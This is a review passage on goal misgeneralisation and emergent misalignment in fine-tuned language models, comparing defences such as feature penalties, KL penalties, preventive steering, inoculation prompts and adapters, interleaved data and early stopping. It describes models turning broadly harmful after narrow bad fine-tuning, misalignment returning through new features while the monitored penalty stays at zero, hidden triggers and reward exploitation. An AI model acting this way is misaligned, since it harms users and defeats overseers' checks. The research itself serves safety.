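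A developer may not have decided what the right reward is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developer meant "lines" rather than "yellow things", and an adversarial search through mazes can't determine which they meant.

### Goals from earlier training

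*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more systematically which goals agents carry into new mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered. They did not test minimax regret, so the evidence that it helps against goal misgeneralisation still seems to come mainly from the three grid worlds.

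The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so a developer can't assume that the same kind of feature will dominate in every environment.

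Earlier goals also persisted after the second stage of training. When both objects were red, for example, the agent learned less about the second object's shape than when their colours differed, presumably because going to red things already earned most of the reward. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change the final behaviour. Separating levels may therefore work less well if a developer adds them only after the agent has learned the wrong goal, though Brown and Young did not test this directly.

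## Constraints on how fine-tuned language models generalise

Fine-tuning can teach a language model much broader behaviour than its training examples contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model learned to write insecure code and also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model harmful in general.

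A model that gives bad financial advice but is otherwise harmless can fit a training set of bad financial answers about as well as a model that is harmful on every subject. Held-out examples from the same set can't distinguish the two, because they are all about finance. Several teams have therefore tested whether an added requirement during training can confine the harmful behaviour to finance.

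### Searching for the features behind the harm

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for internal features that control the general harm, then penalised the model for strengthening them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, then asked it 29 questions on other subjects, such as deception and power-seeking. Two other language models judged 40% of the answers to be misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

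A layer's activations are long lists of numbers that mean little one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites them as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used an existing one with about 131,000 features for layer 20, and narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Run the original model and the misaligned one on 44 prompts, none of them among the 29 test questions. Keep the 250 features whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.
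2. *Steer* the models with each feature by adding αd to the activations at layer 20, where d is the feature's direction and α the strength. A useful feature makes the original model misaligned when pushed one way (induction) and makes the misaligned model better when pushed the other way (repair). Keep the best 40 from each group.
3. For each remaining feature, find the strongest push that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Rank the features by their effect at that strength and keep the top 20.

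Steering matters because a feature can change during fine-tuning without causing harm. When the team skipped the last two steps and penalised the 20 features that had changed most, misalignment fell only partly. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce it.

### A penalty that works in one direction

The 20 features form two sets, K⁺ for those that rose as the model became misaligned and K⁻ for those that fell. Let z be a feature's activation in the model during training and z⁰ its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty, averaged over the words of the training answers, is

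L_block = Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z − z⁰)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z⁰ − z)²

and training minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus λL_block. If a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model, raising it to 0.8 adds 0.09 to the penalty, while lowering it to 0.3 adds nothing. The model can also change any of the other features freely. The direction turned out to be important, since randomly swapping features between the two sets made the penalty much less effective.

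With λ at 1,000, misalignment on the test questions fell from 40% to 21%. With λ at 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better compromise, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the 20 features from the finance model while fine-tuning on six domains, including bad legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. With λ at 13,000, the averages were:

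- 93% less emergent misalignment than with ordinary fine-tuning
- 2.72 percentage points more incoherent answers
- 4.14% lower performance on the fine-tuning task, relative to ordinary fine-tuning

Performance here means giving the bad advice shown in the training data. The test is demanding because the model has to keep one harmful behaviour while avoiding harm elsewhere. The small loss in performance suggests that something close to the narrow outcome was available and that ordinary training did not select it. The whole procedure also worked on two smaller models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen.

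A larger set of 42 features seems to have done even better, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. It reports a reduction in misalignment of between 95% and 98%, and an improvement in task performance of 25% in one place and 40% in another.

The penalty requires much information about the target domain. Someone has to deliberately produce a misaligned model and have prompts that reveal general harm. The developer also has to choose λ, and the figure of 13,000 is one point in a sweep the team measured on the test questions. Strong penalties looked more effective on the 44 prompts used to find the features than on the test questions, so a developer who chose λ on those prompts might make the penalty too weak.

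### How the misalignment returned

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout the run, so the model still satisfied the constraint. A developer who monitored only the penalty would have seen nothing wrong. An image classifier can similarly have a zero gradient on a patch that determines its output.

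One possible explanation is that the features had changed meaning, so the penalty no longer applied to the right ones. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 well, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still plays the same role.

Misalignment also returned when the team froze the layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't act on. This suggests that its return doesn't depend on those layers learning to restore the harmful behaviour.

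The evidence best fits the idea that the layers up to layer 20 had found other features to carry the same signal. The team took the model in which misalignment had returned and, for each word it generated, replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the later layers kept what they had learned. The harmful signal must therefore have been present by layer 20. The replacement undoes everything the first 20 layers learned, so it doesn't show which features carried the signal.

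In a new search of the same model, the team found 20 more features at layer 20. They averaged 14% for induction and repair, compared with 24% for the original 20. When the team penalised a set of 100 features from both searches, misalignment was consistently lower during long training.

Blocking some features could delay misalignment without preventing it. Suppose, for example, that harm equals z₁ + 0.6z₂, that both features start at 0, and that the training data pull harm towards 1. Gradient descent changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so z₁ and z₂ contribute to the initial growth in harm in a ratio of 1 to 0.36. If a penalty holds z₁ at 0, harm grows about a quarter as fast, but it still reaches 1 once z₂ reaches 1.67, and the penalty on z₁ is zero throughout.

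Adding newly found features to the penalty might close these routes one at a time. But the search can find a feature only after a model has used it, so the developer would have to keep training models, testing them for harm and searching for new features.

### Five interventions on four criteria

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not know in advance which data will cause harm. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five interventions that such a company could apply routinely:

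- A *KL penalty* adds λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved from those of the original, safe model. The team measured it on the fine-tuning data, with λ at 0.1.
- *Feature distance* penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations, taken at every fifth layer. The method's name is LDIFS.
- *Preventive steering* adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector is the average difference between the activations when a prompt asks for evil answers and when it asks for helpful ones. While the vector supplies the evil trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
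- *Interleaved data* mixes ordinary examples of good answers into the fine-tuning set, here 5% extra.
- *Inoculation prompting* works like preventive steering but uses words. During training, an instruction tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant. At test time the instruction is gone.

The team also developed a way to select the interleaved examples. They scored each candidate answer by

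s = (L_mis − L_safe) / (L_safe + ε)

where L_mis is its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, L_safe is its loss under the safe model, and ε is a small constant that prevents answers with a tiny L_safe from dominating. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. A high score means that the answer is much less likely to come from a misaligned model, so training on it should work against misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the team filtered them out.

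They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly bad answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows their ratings, with averages over the four datasets in brackets. These are the shares of misaligned answers to general questions, misaligned answers within the training domain, and incoherent answers to general questions.

| Training | Prevents general harm | Learns harmless tasks | Allows narrow harm | Stays coherent |
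|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | not rated (18.8%) | not rated | not rated (35.7%) | not rated (18.1%) |
| KL penalty | yes (1.6%) | partly | no (19.2%) | yes (1.3%) |
| Feature distance | not rated (18.8%) | not rated | not rated (36.0%) | not rated (17.8%) |
| Preventive steering | yes (0.8%) | partly | partly (22.8%) | yes (4.1%) |
| Inoculation prompting | yes (11.5%) | partly | partly (34.6%) | yes (14.0%) |
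| Interleaved data, random | partly (2.2%) | yes | yes (35.5%) | no (18.5%) |
| Interleaved data, selected | yes (1.0%) | yes | yes (36.3%) | yes (13.4%) |

Kaczér and colleagues consider it an advantage if a method allows narrow misalignment, because this shows that the method changes how the model generalises rather than just stopping it from learning. The KL penalty fails this criterion. On the medical data, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.3 reduced general misalignment from 10.3% to 0%, but also reduced narrow misalignment from 52.5% to 6.6%.

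The KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, whether or not it is harmful. The team tested this with arithmetic problems that swapped the meanings of the addition and multiplication symbols. The model solved 30% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. However, the penalty did not hinder performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%.

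Preventive steering did well on both of these tasks but failed in reinforcement learning. Training on school mathematics raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but when the evil vector was added during training at the strength used in the main tests, accuracy fell to 38.3%. In this kind of training the model learns from answers it generates itself, so the vector probably made those answers worse.

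Some of the ratings are hard to match with the numbers. Inoculation prompting gets a "yes" for preventing general harm, although it left 11.5% of answers misaligned. That rating fits the 32-billion-parameter version of the model better, where inoculation reduced misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%. The "partly" that inoculation gets for learning harmless tasks seems harsh, since it did about as well as ordinary training or better on all three tasks. The "yes" for the coherence of selected data is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, because the original model was incoherent only 1.1% of the time.

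Selected data gave the best overall result on the smaller model. On the larger model, the same 5% share of selected data left 4.5% of answers misaligned, which was no better than inoculation prompting and only slightly better than random data (5.2%). Raising the share to 50% brought misalignment below 0.5% on each dataset. Nearly all the scores on these four datasets come from single runs, and the team chose each method's settings using the same kind of misalignment scores, so small differences between methods mean little.

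Interleaved data works for much the same reason as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels. Good answers on general subjects fit the narrow outcome but contradict the general one, so the training data now distinguish between the two. The selection method even worked for insecure code when all the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on bad advice, which suggests that a company wouldn't need to anticipate the exact kind of bad data.

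Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty gave a better compromise than a KL penalty, preventive steering or inoculation prompting. They did not compare it with interleaved data, the simplest of the strong alternatives.

### Replacing the inoculation prompt with an adapter

Inoculation prompting has further drawbacks that an average misalignment score can conceal. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, list four:

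- The prompt has to be able to bring out the bad trait in the first place.
- In reinforcement learning, the prompt can push the model towards trying bad strategies.
- The method can suppress good traits along with the bad one.
- The model may learn to show the bad trait only under certain prompts instead of not learning it at all.

They nevertheless cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, where models had learned to exploit flaws in their reward.

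A simplified model explains the first drawback. Suppose fitting the training data requires a total weight of 1 on the bad trait. If the prompt supplies 0.9, training has to add only 0.1 to the model's parameters, and only this 0.1 remains when the developer removes the prompt. If the model ignores or refuses the prompt, training adds the full 1.

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. They first train one adapter on examples of the bad trait alone. They then freeze it, add a second adapter, and train that on the actual task. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. In the simplified model, the frozen adapter supplies most of the weight even when no prompt could.

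There are also two gated versions. One learns when to turn the frozen adapter down, depending on the text. The other also turns the task adapter up or down to complement it.

The team tested the adapters in nine setups whose training data combined a good trait with a bad one. In one setup, the training answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model was meant to learn to answer in French on any subject without becoming harmful. In the tests described above, by contrast, the wanted behaviour was itself narrow. Riché and colleagues point out that a method that limits all generalisation can look good in tests of that kind. In their own setups, a KL penalty measured on unrelated text did worse on average than inoculation prompting or preventive steering.

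Adapters had a clear advantage over inoculation prompting when prompts couldn't elicit the bad trait. In one setup, every training answer was in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model didn't know. The aim was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. With all three versions of the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

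The side effects depended on the version:

| Version | Bad trait | Good trait | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | strongest suppression | kept less than with inoculation prompting | none found in three setups |
| Gated adapter | more suppression than with preventive steering | kept about as much as with preventive steering | a few weak ones in one setup |
| Complementary gates | about as much suppression as with preventive steering | kept about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning | clearly visible in two setups |

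A hidden trigger is a prompt that brings back the bad trait without asking for it. After inoculation prompting, even telling the model that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant could do this, as could prompts with a similar sentence structure or some of the same words. These triggers were stronger than any the team found with adapters.

Since the team's own list of triggers might miss some, they ran an automated search in conversations with each model. In models trained with the plain or the gated adapter, the search found no triggers that did not already work on the original model. They consider this only weak evidence. The confidence intervals for the averages over nine setups are wide, so the size of the improvement over the other methods is uncertain.

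A test of whether the trait mattered replaced the frozen adapter with a random one of the same size, and the results were similar to those of ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the bad trait somewhat, but less than the right adapter did. A developer therefore has to know which trait to suppress and collect examples of it, although the examples can come from a different subject area than the task.

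### Stopping before the harm appears

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) argues that developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by training for less time. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained matching models on secure code for comparison. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model counted as misaligned if its completions scored significantly worse than those of its secure-code counterpart.

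The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models showed it on both random seeds, and each of those models had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it on one seed but not the other. The seed can therefore affect whether the same data lead to the narrow outcome or the general one, as one would expect from an underspecified pipeline.

These results seem to conflict with the high rates that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found in an 8-billion-parameter model. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Kaczér and colleagues found that the same small model gave 4.0% misaligned answers after training on insecure code but between 19.8% and 26.3% after training on bad advice. Emergent misalignment may therefore be rare in small models trained on code but not in small models generally.

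Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model during training, which lasted about 40 steps. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they identified the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. These copies had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%.

Early stopping had the opposite effect in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs, because it favours whatever a network learns first. Their networks learned the background first, whereas the fine-tuned language models learned the narrow task first.

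The last safe copy came anywhere from step 8 to step 36, and for one model it came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer therefore can't stop after a fixed number of steps and has to test for general harm during training. This makes early stopping a rule for choosing among trained models with information from the target domain. A copy that is "not significantly worse" may still be slightly worse, and a larger test might have placed the last safe copy earlier.

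The team couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping was less dependable on medical data, where it kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein found that harm is harder to separate from the task when the two are close in meaning.

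Two of the models whose training was stopped early were also tested with adversarial prompts. Under these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by about as much as its counterpart trained on secure code. Qwen3-235B had passed the ordinary test, but under adversarial prompts it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.
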